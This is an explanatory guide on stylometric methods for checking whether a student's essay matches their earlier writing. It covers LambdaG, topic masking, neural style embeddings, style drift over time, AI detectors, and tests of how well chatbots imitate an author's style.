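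Oliveira and colleagues chose logistic regression partly because teachers can inspect the weights. On the Swedish students' essays, the largest weight belonged to a plural noun directly before a punctuation mark. The largest weight among the function words belonged to "haven", from "haven't". Another influential pattern, a number followed by a name, matched dates but also the title *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. These weights describe the calculation accurately, but they are poor reasons to give a student. Ines can hardly explain why she ends fewer sentences with a plural noun, though she can discuss why she has stopped using dashes.

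### Masking the topic

With several of these methods, two texts can appear to share an author because they share a subject. One remedy is to mask the topic words before measuring. TextDistortion, which Efstathios Stamatatos proposed in 2017, replaces every word outside a list of very common ones with an asterisk. POSNoise, by Halvani and Lukas Graner, replaces words that carry the topic with their part of speech and keeps function words, common phrases and punctuation. In an example from Nini and colleagues, masking turns the restaurant review sentence "Our meal started with a basket of freshly baked baguette and focaccia" into "Our NOUN started with a NOUN of ADVERB VERB NOUN and NOUN."

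Halvani and Graner found that POSNoise did better than TextDistortion in 34 of 42 comparisons. It clearly helped when the texts were on different subjects, but often did harm when they were on the same one. Masking content removes real evidence as well as misleading evidence. For example, a part-of-speech label would hide Ines's habitual misspelling of "separate", one of the most recognisable features of her writing. A sensible analyst would mask the text for the calculation and examine the spelling on its own.

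### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues built a method, LambdaG, on masked text. Its premise is that people store many short grammatical sequences as habits, which differ from person to person. For example, one academic may routinely write "it is known that", while another prefers "it is well established that". The method tests whether the grammar of the questioned text is more probable for the supposed author than for other people.

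A program first masks all the texts with POSNoise and splits them into sentences. From the author's earlier writing it builds a grammar model, a table of probabilities for the next token given up to nine tokens before it. A token here is a function word, a punctuation mark or a part-of-speech label. The program then draws a random sample of sentences from the reference writers, equal in number to the author's sentences, and builds a second model from it. It repeats this step until it has 100 reference models. Finally, it goes through the questioned text and calculates for each token

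λ(token) = (1/r) × Σⱼ log [P(token | preceding tokens; author's model) ÷ P(token | preceding tokens; reference model j)],

where r is the number of reference models and j runs from 1 to r. The sum of λ over all the tokens is the score for the text. A positive total favours the author and a negative total favours somebody else.

In an example with two reference models, Ines's model gives "but" a probability of 0.20 after a comma, and the reference models give it 0.10 and 0.05. The ratios are 2 and 4, their natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04, which counts in favour of Ines. Her model gives "however" a probability of 0.001 at the start of a sentence, and the reference models give it 0.010 and 0.008, so the average logarithm is −2.19. Together the two tokens contribute −1.15, which counts against Ines. A sequence such as "of the" contributes almost nothing, because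 it is common in every model. If Ines had never begun a sentence with "however", a simple table would give it a probability of zero, and that one word would rule her out. The program avoids this with smoothing, which reserves some probability for sequences it has not seen.

Nini and colleagues compared eight methods on twelve collections of texts. LambdaG was the most accurate on seven collections and second on four. Its accuracy ranged from 95.5% on chat logs to 70.5% on Reuters news articles, which other people had often edited. According to the published counts, LambdaG wrongly rejected 4.5% of the pairs of texts by the same author in the chat logs, 25% in the academic papers and 35% in the news articles. Academic prose is probably the closest of these to student essays, and it leaves writers less freedom than chat does. The rate may be lower than 25% in schools, though, because each researcher's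 two papers were on average almost 16 years apart.

The choice of reference writers matters less for LambdaG than for the impostors method. When Nini and colleagues used academic papers as the reference texts for chat logs, a mismatch that analysts would avoid in practice, accuracy fell by 0.27 but stayed above chance. They suggest that the reference texts mainly serve to discount sequences that everybody uses. All these tests were in English, and a language with more word endings may need a different kind of grammar model.

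COAV, an older relative of LambdaG, uses a file compressor instead of a grammar model. Compressors save space by predicting what comes next, so they shrink a text more when it resembles what they have already processed. COAV compresses the questioned text, the earlier writing and the two joined together, then turns the three file sizes into a distance. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it was less accurate than LambdaG on all twelve collections.

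Because LambdaG's score is a sum over tokens, an analyst can colour each word by its contribution. In one chat log, the program highlighted "she didn't" at the start of a message. Only two other people in the collection used the phrase, and neither began a message with it. Nini and colleagues coloured only the words that pointed towards the author, but the same calculation can pick out words that point away from the author, which is what Ines's teacher would need. An analyst still has to search the texts to find out why a word stands out, but can then give Ines a reason she could check, such as "you have never begun a sentence with 'however', and this essay does so six times."

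### Siamese networks and style embeddings

In all the methods so far, a person chooses what to count. A neural network can instead learn which features to compare, given enough pairs of texts whose authorship is known. A Siamese network passes both texts through identical copies of one network, and each copy turns its text into a list of numbers. Further layers compare the two lists and produce a similarity score.

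Stavngaard and colleagues trained a network on about 935,000 pairs of Danish school essays by 5,418 students. The network takes only characters as input. Its first layers contain 1,200 small pattern detectors, 700 of which scan stretches of eight characters and 500 stretches of four. For each detector, the network keeps only the strongest response in each essay. It then passes the differences between the two essays' responses through four more layers, which give a similarity between 0 and 1. The system compares a new essay with each of the student's earlier ones and averages the scores, giving recent essays more weight. It flags the new essay if the result is below 0.57.

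Few schools have 935,000 pairs to train a network on, and a network trained elsewhere may not work well on their students' writing. AdHominem, a Siamese network that processes characters, words and sentences in separate stages, came first in the PAN tests of 2020. When Nini and colleagues adapted it to their twelve collections, its accuracy on several of them was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had much less text for each collection than such a network normally needs.

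A style embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text. The network learns to do this so that texts by the same author lie close together, and an analyst can then use it on any author without further training. LUAR, one of the best-known of these networks, was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. It turns 16 samples of a person's writing, each 32 tokens long, into 512 numbers. STAR, which other researchers first tested on social media posts, works similarly.

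Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty over many pairs of texts, which moves each author's texts closer together and different authors' texts farther apart. In the version that Nini and colleagues used to adapt LUAR, the penalty for two texts by one author is the distance between them. For two texts by different authors, the penalty is 2 minus the distance, or zero if they are more than 2 apart. A pair at a distance of 0.5 therefore gets a penalty of 0.5 if one person wrote both texts and 1.5 if two people did.

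The network is not explicitly trained to ignore the topic, which can be a useful clue when people keep writing about the same things. On the Reuters articles, LUAR was right 81.2% of the time with the full text but only 58.3% with the topic words masked. Journalists often cover one subject for years, so part of the higher figure probably comes from recognising the subject. The masked text was also unlike anything in LUAR's original training, which may explain some of the fall. On the question-and-answer posts, where the topic was misleading, masking raised LUAR's accuracy from 61.4% to 68.0%.

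Embeddings give a non-specialist almost nothing to examine. The teacher could tell Ines that her essay lies 1.4 units from her earlier work, but none of the embedding's 512 numbers corresponds to a habit that either of them could find on the page. The teacher's best argument would be a track record, such as how often the network had wrongly rejected essays by similar students at that distance. Zeng and Nini add that LUAR and STAR may react partly to general signs of machine writing, as well as to the absence of the author's habits. This could help to catch chatbot text, but a large distance would then not measure only how far the essay departs from Ines's habits.

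### Running an AI detector on the old and new texts

Earlier writing can also serve as a check on an ordinary AI detector. The teacher runs the detector on both the questioned text and the earlier texts, then compares the scores. A detector may give some people high scores because they write plain, predictable English, in which case their earlier texts should score high too. There seems to be little published testing of this check.

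Suppose a detector scores texts from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more machine-like, and gives Marek's questioned essay 71. Whether that score is suspicious depends on how his six earlier texts score. If they score between 58 and 74, the 71 is normal for him and gives the tutor no reason to suspect a chatbot. If they score between 2 and 9, his usual style can't explain the high score. The two school essays from before ChatGPT are especially useful, because a high score on either is almost certainly the detector's mistake. A high score on a later essay written at home could equally mean that Marek used a chatbot then too.

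The comparison is fair only if the tutor uses passages of similar length and type and runs them all through the same version of the detector, since companies update their products. Exam answers may score lower than homework simply because they contain more mistakes. A detector that relies on word predictability can also mislead, because its language model may have been trained on a well-known novelist's old books. Those books could then look machine-like, which would hide a real rise in the score of her new manuscript.

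How much the tutor learns from scoring the old texts depends on the detector. One that almost never flags human writing will usually give them all low scores, which the tutor could have assumed. If the detector flags nearly everything, old and new texts alike will get high scores, and the check is valuable because it shows that the tutor can't use this detector to judge this writer's work.

A detector places each text on a single scale from human to machine, so even a perfect result would not measure Marek's style. His short, blunt sentences and a friend's long, ornate ones might both score 4, and the check would then miss an essay the friend had written. A rise in the score means that the new text looks more like machine writing than the old ones did. Marek could have caused it by using a chatbot, running his own sentences through a grammar tool, or learning to write more formally.

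## Allowing for change in a writer's style over time

Marek was about 16 when he wrote the oldest essay that his tutor kept, and he is now 22. Natural changes in his writing since then, which researchers call style drift, add to the distance between that essay and the one in doubt. Cafiero, Ing and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Am Too Old For This Style!* that most authorship software treats a writer's style as constant. A school has to allow for drift, however, because teenagers' writing changes quickly.

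### The Danish ghostwriting study

Stavngaard and colleagues took changes in students' writing style over time into account in their ghostwriting detector. Their essays came from Lectio, an online platform that 90% of Danish high schools use. They removed names and the first 200 characters of each essay, which might have identified the student, and left out students with fewer than five essays. That left 131,095 essays by 10,095 students, or about thirteen each, averaging roughly 1,000 words. They trained their Siamese network on some of the students, tuned the system on others and tested it on the remaining 3,688.

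The network gives each earlier essay a similarity to the new one, between 0 and 1, and the system then combines these similarities into one score. Stavngaard and colleagues tried taking the highest or lowest, holding a majority vote, and averaging with various weights. The best rule was an average in which an essay's weight shrinks exponentially with its age:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …), with w = e^(−0.1 × age in months),

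where each s is the similarity between the new essay and one earlier essay. The weight halves about every seven months, so a year-old essay counts for less than a third as much as a brand-new one. The system flags the new essay if the score is below 0.57. The published formula omits the division, but without it the score would rise with every essay in the file and could exceed 1.

Giving recent essays more weight can change the verdict. For example, a student's earlier essays might be 1, 12 and 24 months old, with similarities of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75 to the new one. The plain average is 0.63, which passes. The weights are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.09, so the weighted score is (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.07) ÷ 1.30, or about 0.55, and the system flags the essay. The new essay is oddly more similar to the two-year-old work than to last month's. A student whose style is drifting would normally show the opposite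 pattern, say 0.75, 0.50 and 0.40. The plain average of 0.55 would flag her, but the weighted score of 0.67 would clear her.

Stavngaard and colleagues compared the network with Burrows's Delta and with support vector machines. They trained a separate support vector machine for each student to distinguish that student's essays from other people's. The false positive rates below follow from their published figures.

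| | Accuracy | Catch rate | False accusation share | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta | 67.7% | 80.6% | 35.7% | 45% |
| Support vector machines | 72.0% | 68.9% | 26.6% | 25% |
| Network | 87.5% | 89.6% | 14.1% | 15% |
| Network, stricter setting | 86.4% | 82.5% | 10.6% | 10% |

For the stricter setting, they tuned the system to keep the false accusation share below 10%, but the share was slightly higher on new students. The best decay rate for this setting was 0.16 a month, which halves an essay's weight in just over four months.

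The test was artificial in that somebody else had written a far larger share of the essays than in a real class. Those essays also came from other high-school students, and a professional ghostwriter or a chatbot may be easier or harder to recognise. Some of the "genuine" essays were probably bought. If 1% of them were, about nine of the 147 apparent mistakes per thousand were actually correct. Stavngaard and colleagues don't report how well a plain average did, so it is unclear how much the weighting helped.

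For Marek, the same weights would work badly. The two school essays from before ChatGPT, which are the most certain to be his own, would together get less than half a percent of the weight. His exam essay from May 2026 would get 45%, and the essay he wrote at home in March 2026, the only text his tutor hesitated to keep, would get 37%. The tutor should probably use a slower decay, since Marek is older than the Danish students, and limit the weight of any text that nobody saw him write.

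Weighting recent texts heavily also lets undetected cheating change the standard used to judge later work. If a student hands in one essay a month and a chatbot starts writing them, the chatbot's essays will carry at least half the weight in that standard after seven months.

### How students' style develops

In *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School*, three of the same researchers (Lorenzen, Hjuler and Alstrup, 2019) used a network of the same design to measure how similar each student's later essays were to that student's first two. A program then sorted the 3,688 resulting curves, which covered up to 30 months, into five groups.

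| Students | Similarity to the student's first two essays |
|---|---|
| 603 (16%) | Falls fast in the first year and ends lowest of all |
| 720 (20%) | Falls steadily, from about 0.84 to about 0.4 |
| 884 (24%) | Falls in the first year, then partly recovers |
| 969 (26%) | Falls slowly, to about 0.6 |
| 512 (14%) | Falls least, to about 0.75 |

Essays by different students had an average similarity of 0.35. The first group ended below that, so their final essays were no more like their own early work than another student's would be. A school that compared final essays only with first essays, using a threshold near 0.57, would flag the typical student in the first two groups, which make up 36% of the total. Lorenzen and colleagues suggest checking whether groups such as the last one, whose style changes least, are representative in gender, race and social status. The first two groups need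 the same check, because false accusations could otherwise fall mostly on one kind of student.

Part of this drift may come from essays getting longer. The average length almost doubled in the first group, and Lorenzen and colleagues think the network treats length as part of style. The similarities are also noisy. The network was right only 72% of the time on single pairs of essays, which is another reason to average over many earlier texts.

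Methods that favour recent work suit the third group poorly. These students moved away from their early style, then partly returned to it from around the first summer holiday, so an essay from two years ago may match their current writing better than one from last year. A teacher can check for this by setting aside some essays the student is known to have written and seeing whether the essays closest to them in time are also the most similar.

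Students' writing also grew less alike. On average, two third-year students wrote no more alike than a third-year and a first-year, and sometimes less. If the teacher uses first-year students as the reference writers for a final-year essay, she will underestimate how much final-year writing normally varies.

### Drift in adult writers

Adults' writing changes too. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied prolific writers on Reddit, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They modeled each person's style from their first 50 texts, then measured how much probability the model assigned to the true author of each later text. The probability fell as more time passed, dropping sharply within the first 24 months. The fall was steep on Reddit and the mailing lists but small on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Changes of topic may explain some of the fall, since no model completely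 separates topic from style.

The authors could have become erratic, added a new style to their old ones, or moved to a different style. Yadav and colleagues tested these possibilities by fitting separate models to successive runs of 50 texts. Each model recognised other texts from its own period well, and the number of styles per author stayed about the same. The authors had therefore moved to a different style without becoming less consistent, so their recent texts remained a good standard for comparison. In a related analysis, a model with two or more styles gave the best fit for 79% of authors, so a text that seems unlike a writer's other work may be in a style the writer already uses elsewhere.

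In fiction, most of the change seems to come early. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999 and found that writers' pace of change fell steeply with age. *Does "Late Style" Exist?* examined twelve novelists and found distinctive early styles but no statistically distinct late ones. A debut novel may therefore be a poor standard for judging a writer's fifth book, even if the fourth would be a good one.

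Henry James's style changed throughout his career, but software can still identify his novels. In *Stylometry, Chronology and the Styles of Henry James* (2006), Hoover used frequent words to separate 19 of them into early, intermediate and late groups. When Hoover mixed novels by James with 34 by eight other Americans, the same methods correctly attributed both early and late James, because his novels were closer to one another than to anyone else's. A teacher who only checks a student's texts against a fixed threshold could mistake a change in style for a different author, which is a good reason to include reference writers. Hoover also warns against assuming that every author's style drifts with time. Charles Dickens's early and late novels separated less neatly than James's, and Willa Cather's formed groups unrelated to date.

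James later revised several early novels for a collected edition. The revised versions moved towards his late style but still grouped with their originals. A text revised years later can therefore show traces of both periods, so the analyst should ask when the author first wrote it and when they last revised it.

Illness can also alter a writer's language. Hirst and Feng (2012), in *Changes in Style in Authors with Alzheimer's Disease*, describe an earlier comparison by Le, Lancashire and colleagues (2011). Iris Murdoch, who had Alzheimer's disease, and Agatha Christie, who may have had it, used a poorer vocabulary and repeated more phrases in their late novels, while P. D. James, who stayed healthy, did not. Hirst and Feng then tested whether a classifier could tell each novelist's late books from those of her prime using common features of style other than these known symptoms.

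| | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing "prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Murdoch | 84.7% | 81.7% |
| Christie | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| James | 75.2% | 55.8% |

The classifier was expected to succeed with Murdoch and Christie and fail with James, but it beat guessing by the widest margin on James, the healthy writer. Its small gain on Murdoch could be due to chance. A second method could not reliably separate the periods of any of the three writers. The results provide little evidence about Alzheimer's, but they suggest that a healthy novelist's style can change enough for software to detect.

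In *Detecting Dementia Using Lexical Analysis*, Pattison, Begde and Wilcockson (2026) report that the variety of Terry Pratchett's adjectives fell below a cut-off with a novel published in May 1998, almost ten years before his dementia diagnosis. But his books grew by about a third from around that time, and longer texts repeat more words. The researchers calculated a measure meant to correct for length, but its published minimum, maximum and average for adjectives are identical to the uncorrected ones, so the correction may not have worked. A teacher who compares the vocabulary of a 750-word essay with that of a 2,000-word one faces the same problem.

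People writing in a second language may change quickly in the features that stylometry relies on. A Russian speaker who learns when to use "the", for example, starts using the most common word in English at a different rate. Direct evidence on how individual learners change is thin, and chatbots have made it harder to collect. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) used Grammarly to score the English of research abstracts. Non-native speakers' abstracts improved after ChatGPT's release, with no significant change in the preceding years. A whole group rarely learns English that suddenly, so most of the improvement is probably machine editing. A teacher can't make that inference about one student whose use of articles and verb endings has improved, because a single learner may improve that quickly.

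### Picking up words from machines

People can also adopt a chatbot's words and later use them without its help. Speech gives better evidence of this than writing, since unscripted speech isn't pasted from a chatbot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous talk, and have since extended the data to April 2026. They compared how often speakers used words that ChatGPT favours with a forecast based on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the forecast in the second year after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13.

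Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without intending to, but not that they keep using them for weeks.

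Some of these words have since gone out of fashion. By the last six months of the data, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the forecast, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began avoiding "delve" once it became known as a chatbot word. A list of suspicious words compiled in 2023 is therefore unreliable for judging an essay written in 2026.

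Written evidence is harder to interpret. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes Mak and Walasek's study of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. Vocabulary and formality shifted after ChatGPT appeared, and GPT rewrites of older reports showed several of the same changes. The students may have pasted in machine text, imitated it, or both. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that researchers who adopted GPT moved towards its style, while the style of non-adopters stayed the same. This suggests that direct use accounts for much of the change in research writing.

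Individuals also respond differently to the spread of chatbots. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) compared messages that 2,100 people had posted on the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. For each person, they measured whether the later messages were more typical of recent language models. They classed 18% of the people as having moved towards machine-like style and 21% as having stayed distinct from it. Another 41% changed only moderately, and the rest fitted no group. Doshi and Li did not know who had used a chatbot, so they could not tell whether people's own writing had changed or chatbots had helped write the messages.

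If Ines's eleventh essay contains "meticulous" and "showcase" for the first time, she may have picked them up from a chatbot she used for revision, so such words are weak evidence that a machine wrote the essay. Function words may be safer to rely on, but Yakura and colleagues removed the most common ones before counting, so we can't confirm that from their results.

### A sudden break or a gradual drift

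A teacher who knows when a student wrote each text can put the texts in order and see whether the latest one continues a trend. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) did this for research abstracts. It fitted a straight line to each feature for 2014 to 2022, extended the line to 2023, and tested whether the 2023 abstracts fell further from the line than earlier ones had. All the features it tested deviated significantly from their trends.

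The same idea works on a small scale. Suppose the average sentence length in Ines's ten essays, oldest first, was 12.4, 12.1, 13.5, 13.0, 14.6, 14.1, 15.3, 15.0, 16.4 and 16.6 words. The best-fitting straight line rises by half a word per essay and predicts 17.0 words for the eleventh. All ten essays are within 0.6 words of the line. An eleventh essay averaging 17.5 words per sentence would fit the trend well, even though it would be two standard deviations above her average and higher than any earlier essay, while one averaging 24 words would depart from the trend.

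When several texts follow the suspected change, the teacher can test whether a sudden step fits better than a gradual slope. The next table gives the dashes per thousand words in seven essays by each of two invented students. The other columns show the sum of squared errors for each fit.

| Dashes, oldest essay first | One constant average | A straight line | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 11, 12, 1, 0, 2 | 211 | 56 | 4 |
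| 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 112 | 0 | 28 |

A step fits the first student best. The second student changed steadily, but adding a step still cuts the error of the fit from 112 to 28. A program that looks only for jumps in the average could therefore report a break that never happened, so the analyst should always try a slope as well.

Chance can also produce a pattern. If the first student's three low dash counts had fallen at random among the seven essays, they would have been in the last three one time in 35. That is fairly strong evidence of change if the teacher had decided beforehand to look at dashes, but much weaker if she picked the most striking of forty features. *The Evolution of the Idiolect over the Lifetime* accounts for chance across whole careers by calculating whether the stylistic distances between a novelist's dated works match their chronology more closely than chance would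 explain.

Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023), in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, automated the search for breaks in style to find when a hijacker starts posting machine-written tweets from somebody's account. Their program tracks features such as punctuation and sentence length from tweet to tweet and looks for an abrupt change in each feature. If at least 15% of the features change, it reports a change of author at the point where most of those changes occur. On artificial timelines of 25 tweets, it found the exact tweet 82% of the time and came within two tweets 89% of the time.

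The task was easier than the one a school faces. Every timeline in that test switched from human tweets to machine tweets exactly once, and the machine tweets came from GPT-2 and similar early models. Kumarage and colleagues did not test whether the program would also react to a second human author or to ordinary changes in one person's style over time. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) applies the idea within a single text, looking for the places where human and machine passages meet. This could help if a chatbot wrote only half of an essay.

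The way style is measured can also create an apparent break. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike when ChatGPT appeared, but then withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026). The similarity measure rose with comment length, which had fallen from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. When Liu compared comments of similar length, the break disappeared. Liu also tested more than two thousand other dates as turning points, and ChatGPT's launch did not stand out among them. The rise that Yakura and colleagues found passed a similar check. When they tested earlier dates, they found no comparable increase in words typical of ChatGPT.

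Even a real break in style doesn't show what caused it. The first student's dashes might have vanished because a chatbot started writing her essays, but they could also have vanished because she installed a grammar checker or a new teacher told her to stop using them. The date of the break adds little, since a student who changes schools in the month she first tries a chatbot has two possible reasons for writing differently. A smooth trend doesn't rule out a chatbot either. A student who lets a chatbot write one more paragraph each month may change about as gradually as a classmate who is learning to write.

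## How well the comparison recognises machine-written text

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from telling one person's writing from another's. A chatbot's writing might be easier to tell from Ines's than a classmate's is, because it has patterns that no student shares. But it might be harder if someone gives the chatbot one of her essays and asks for another in the same style. Researchers have tested both cases, and the share of imitations that the comparison rejected ranged from almost none to all.

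### The Melbourne study

Oliveira and colleagues ran the test closest to the situation in a school. They used 1,889 texts by 506 students in three collections: essays by Swedish students of English, short answers by 46 students at the University of Melbourne, and reports by 20 students on the Melbourne software engineering course. Their version of feature vector difference, trained only on human writing, compares the questioned text with a profile built from the student's earlier texts.

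On human texts, the AUC ranged from 0.68 for the Swedish essays to 0.83 for the reports. Even the lowest AUC was higher than that of 12 of the 13 programs entered in a 2014 contest on the same essays.

Oliveira and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the questions that the Melbourne students had answered, such as why they had chosen the university and how they would advise an anxious classmate. They replaced the texts by other students, which made up half of the test cases, with GPT-4's answers. Its short answers were about as long as the students', so length did little to distinguish them. In a second version, GPT-4 also received one of the student's answers to a different question and was told to imitate its style. That answer stayed among the student's earlier texts, which should have made the imitation easier to accept as the student's own.

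| Share of texts that the method rejected | Short answers | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's text | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4, no instructions about style | 60.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4, told to imitate the student | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| The student's own text (estimate) | 17–19% | 23–25% |

The method accepted 39 of every 100 ordinary GPT-4 short answers as the student's own work. It was no better at rejecting them than at rejecting answers by other students. On the longer reports, it accepted 21 of every 100.

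Oliveira and colleagues don't report how often the method rejected genuine texts, but their other figures allow an estimate. Half of the cases were genuine, so if the method answered every case, its accuracy is the average of its success rates on genuine texts and on the rest. For short answers by humans, accuracy was 72.6% and success on other people's texts was 62.5%. Success on genuine texts was therefore 2 × 72.6 − 62.5, or 82.7%, so the method rejected about 17% of them. The same calculation with the GPT-4 versions gives up to 19%. These estimates would change if the method left many cases unanswered, because the published accuracy measure gives partial credit for those. In a class of 30 honest students, a false positive rate of 17% would flag about five on a single short answer, and a rate of 24% about seven on a report.

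These figures fit badly with Oliveira and colleagues' conclusion that the method "effectively distinguished" students' texts from machine texts. They also acknowledge that they did not test any text to which both a student and a machine had contributed, although they claim in the abstract that the method measures collaboration between humans and AI at the level of words and sentences.

More surprisingly, GPT-4's text was caught more often when it tried to imitate the student. Oliveira and colleagues noticed that it sometimes reproduced a student's vocabulary and typing errors but tended to overdo the style, with flowery language and unnatural phrasing, especially for students with a strong vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish that imitations are easier to catch. The 90 verdicts on machine reports come from only 18 cases, which the researchers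 ran five times each. With 18 independent cases, a rate of 79% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. The short answers supplied 52 cases, which gives a margin of about 13 points, the same size as the gap between the plain and the imitative answers.

A good AI detector does much better on this task. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of the machine-written texts and had no false positives. The two tests used different texts and chatbots, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain fully. If a teacher only wants to know whether a chatbot wrote a whole essay, a good detector is a better tool than this kind of comparison with the student's earlier writing.

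### Imitations of emails, messages and tweets

Zeng and Nini focused on imitation texts, which are written by a machine instructed or trained to copy a particular author's style. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target author's writing and a text by somebody else, and it rewrote that text in the target's style. The targets were employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails became public after its collapse, and people who had written text messages or tweets. The four prompting conditions ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which GPT-4o made plans, wrote several drafts and voted on them.

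Zeng and Nini checked the results with six methods: n-gram tracing, the impostors method, LambdaG and the neural networks AdHominem, LUAR and STAR. To make the scores comparable, they converted each one into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the texts have the same author than if they have different authors. If 2% of same-author comparisons and 20% of different-author comparisons produce a certain score, its likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is −1. A negative logarithm favours different authors, and a logarithm equal to zero favours neither explanation.

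Most of the imitations received negative values, in all three genres and with all four kinds of prompt. The elaborate prompts did not work consistently better than the single-sentence prompt. STAR gave the imitations the most strongly negative values, while AdHominem's values stayed close to zero and so gave little evidence either way. The tweets were the easiest to reject and the emails the hardest.

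Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than ordinary texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These increases are large partly because the rates for ordinary emails were low. A rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the ordinary emails by other people, and n-gram tracing at most 71%. LambdaG and the impostors method accepted slightly more imitations than ordinary texts by others.

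The experiment's design could make the methods look better than they are. Within each genre, GPT-4o rewrote the same source text for every target, which keeps the content constant but means the whole experiment uses only three source texts. Some of the original writer's habits may also have survived the rewriting. A method could then reject an imitation because it detected those habits, not because GPT-4o had failed to copy the target. This problem would not arise when a chatbot writes a student's essay from scratch, because there is no source text by another person.

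### A test with models from 2026

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were available in January 2026. The human texts were Amazon product reviews of about 700 words. From 2,144 reviewers, they picked the 100 with the most consistent style. Each model wrote 400 reviews. For each one, it received three reviews by one person and had to write another in that person's style about a different type of product.

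Gupta and Ishihara measured distances with LUAR, which works well on these reviews (its AUC on pairs of human-written reviews was 0.96). Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the author's real reviews was less than 0.265.

| Model | Mean distance from the author | Accepted as the author's |
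|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |

The sixth model, GPT 5.2 Pro, also had no successes. Detailed instructions about style made little difference to most of the models.

Gemini 3 Pro owed much of its success to copying. On average, each of its reviews contained between three and four sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared two sets of three real reviews by the same person, they found fewer than one such match on average. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Telling it not to copy had little effect. A teacher who has a student's earlier essays can look for this kind of imitation by searching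 for repeated sentences, and the student can check any matches. Matches are evidence but not proof, because honest writers also reuse a sentence now and then.

Even the successful imitations might not fool a careful analyst. Gupta and Ishihara used one threshold for everyone, but they had chosen unusually consistent writers, whose own reviews were only 0.13 apart on average. An imitation at a distance of 0.25 would pass that threshold, even though it would be almost twice as far from the author's reviews as they are from one another. A teacher who holds out each genuine text in turn, as Marek's tutor does, would probably notice the difference.

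Most models imitated an author more closely when the author's samples were more alike. The correlation was strongest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order. How much an author differed from other reviewers did not matter. A writer like Ines, with steady and conspicuous habits, may therefore be easy to recognise but also fairly easy to copy. Some of the correlation may be simple arithmetic, though, because any text tends to lie farther from a scattered set of samples than from a tight one.

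### The wrong author or a machine

In Gupta and Ishihara's test, most of the models trying to imitate a target wrote text that was farther from the target's writing than a randomly chosen human reviewer's would be. Zeng and Nini similarly found that LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's text more readily than other people's. A method that measured only the absence of the author's habits should give similar results for a chatbot's text and a stranger's, so machine text must have features of its own that add to the distance.

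One such feature is a more varied vocabulary. Zeng and Nini cut the human and machine texts to the same length and compared them in three ways. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is one word's share of the text. The third measure is the size of the text after a file compressor has shrunk it, which is smaller when the text repeats itself.

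Suppose Ines writes, "I liked the book but the end was sad, but I liked it." Her sentence has thirteen words, nine of them distinct, so the type-token ratio is 0.69 and the entropy is 3.1 bits. A chatbot might write, "The novel is engaging, although its melancholy conclusion lingers long after you finish." All thirteen of those words are distinct, so the ratio is 1 and the entropy is 3.7 bits. Single sentences prove nothing, but across Zeng and Nini's collections the imitations scored higher than the authors' own texts on all three measures. This agrees with what Shan and colleagues found.

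This would explain the result for n-gram tracing, which relies on people repeating their favourite phrases. A text that seldom repeats anything has fewer chances of a match. Gupta and Ishihara's results are consistent with this explanation, since the models other than Gemini generally reused fewer of the author's phrases than the author did.

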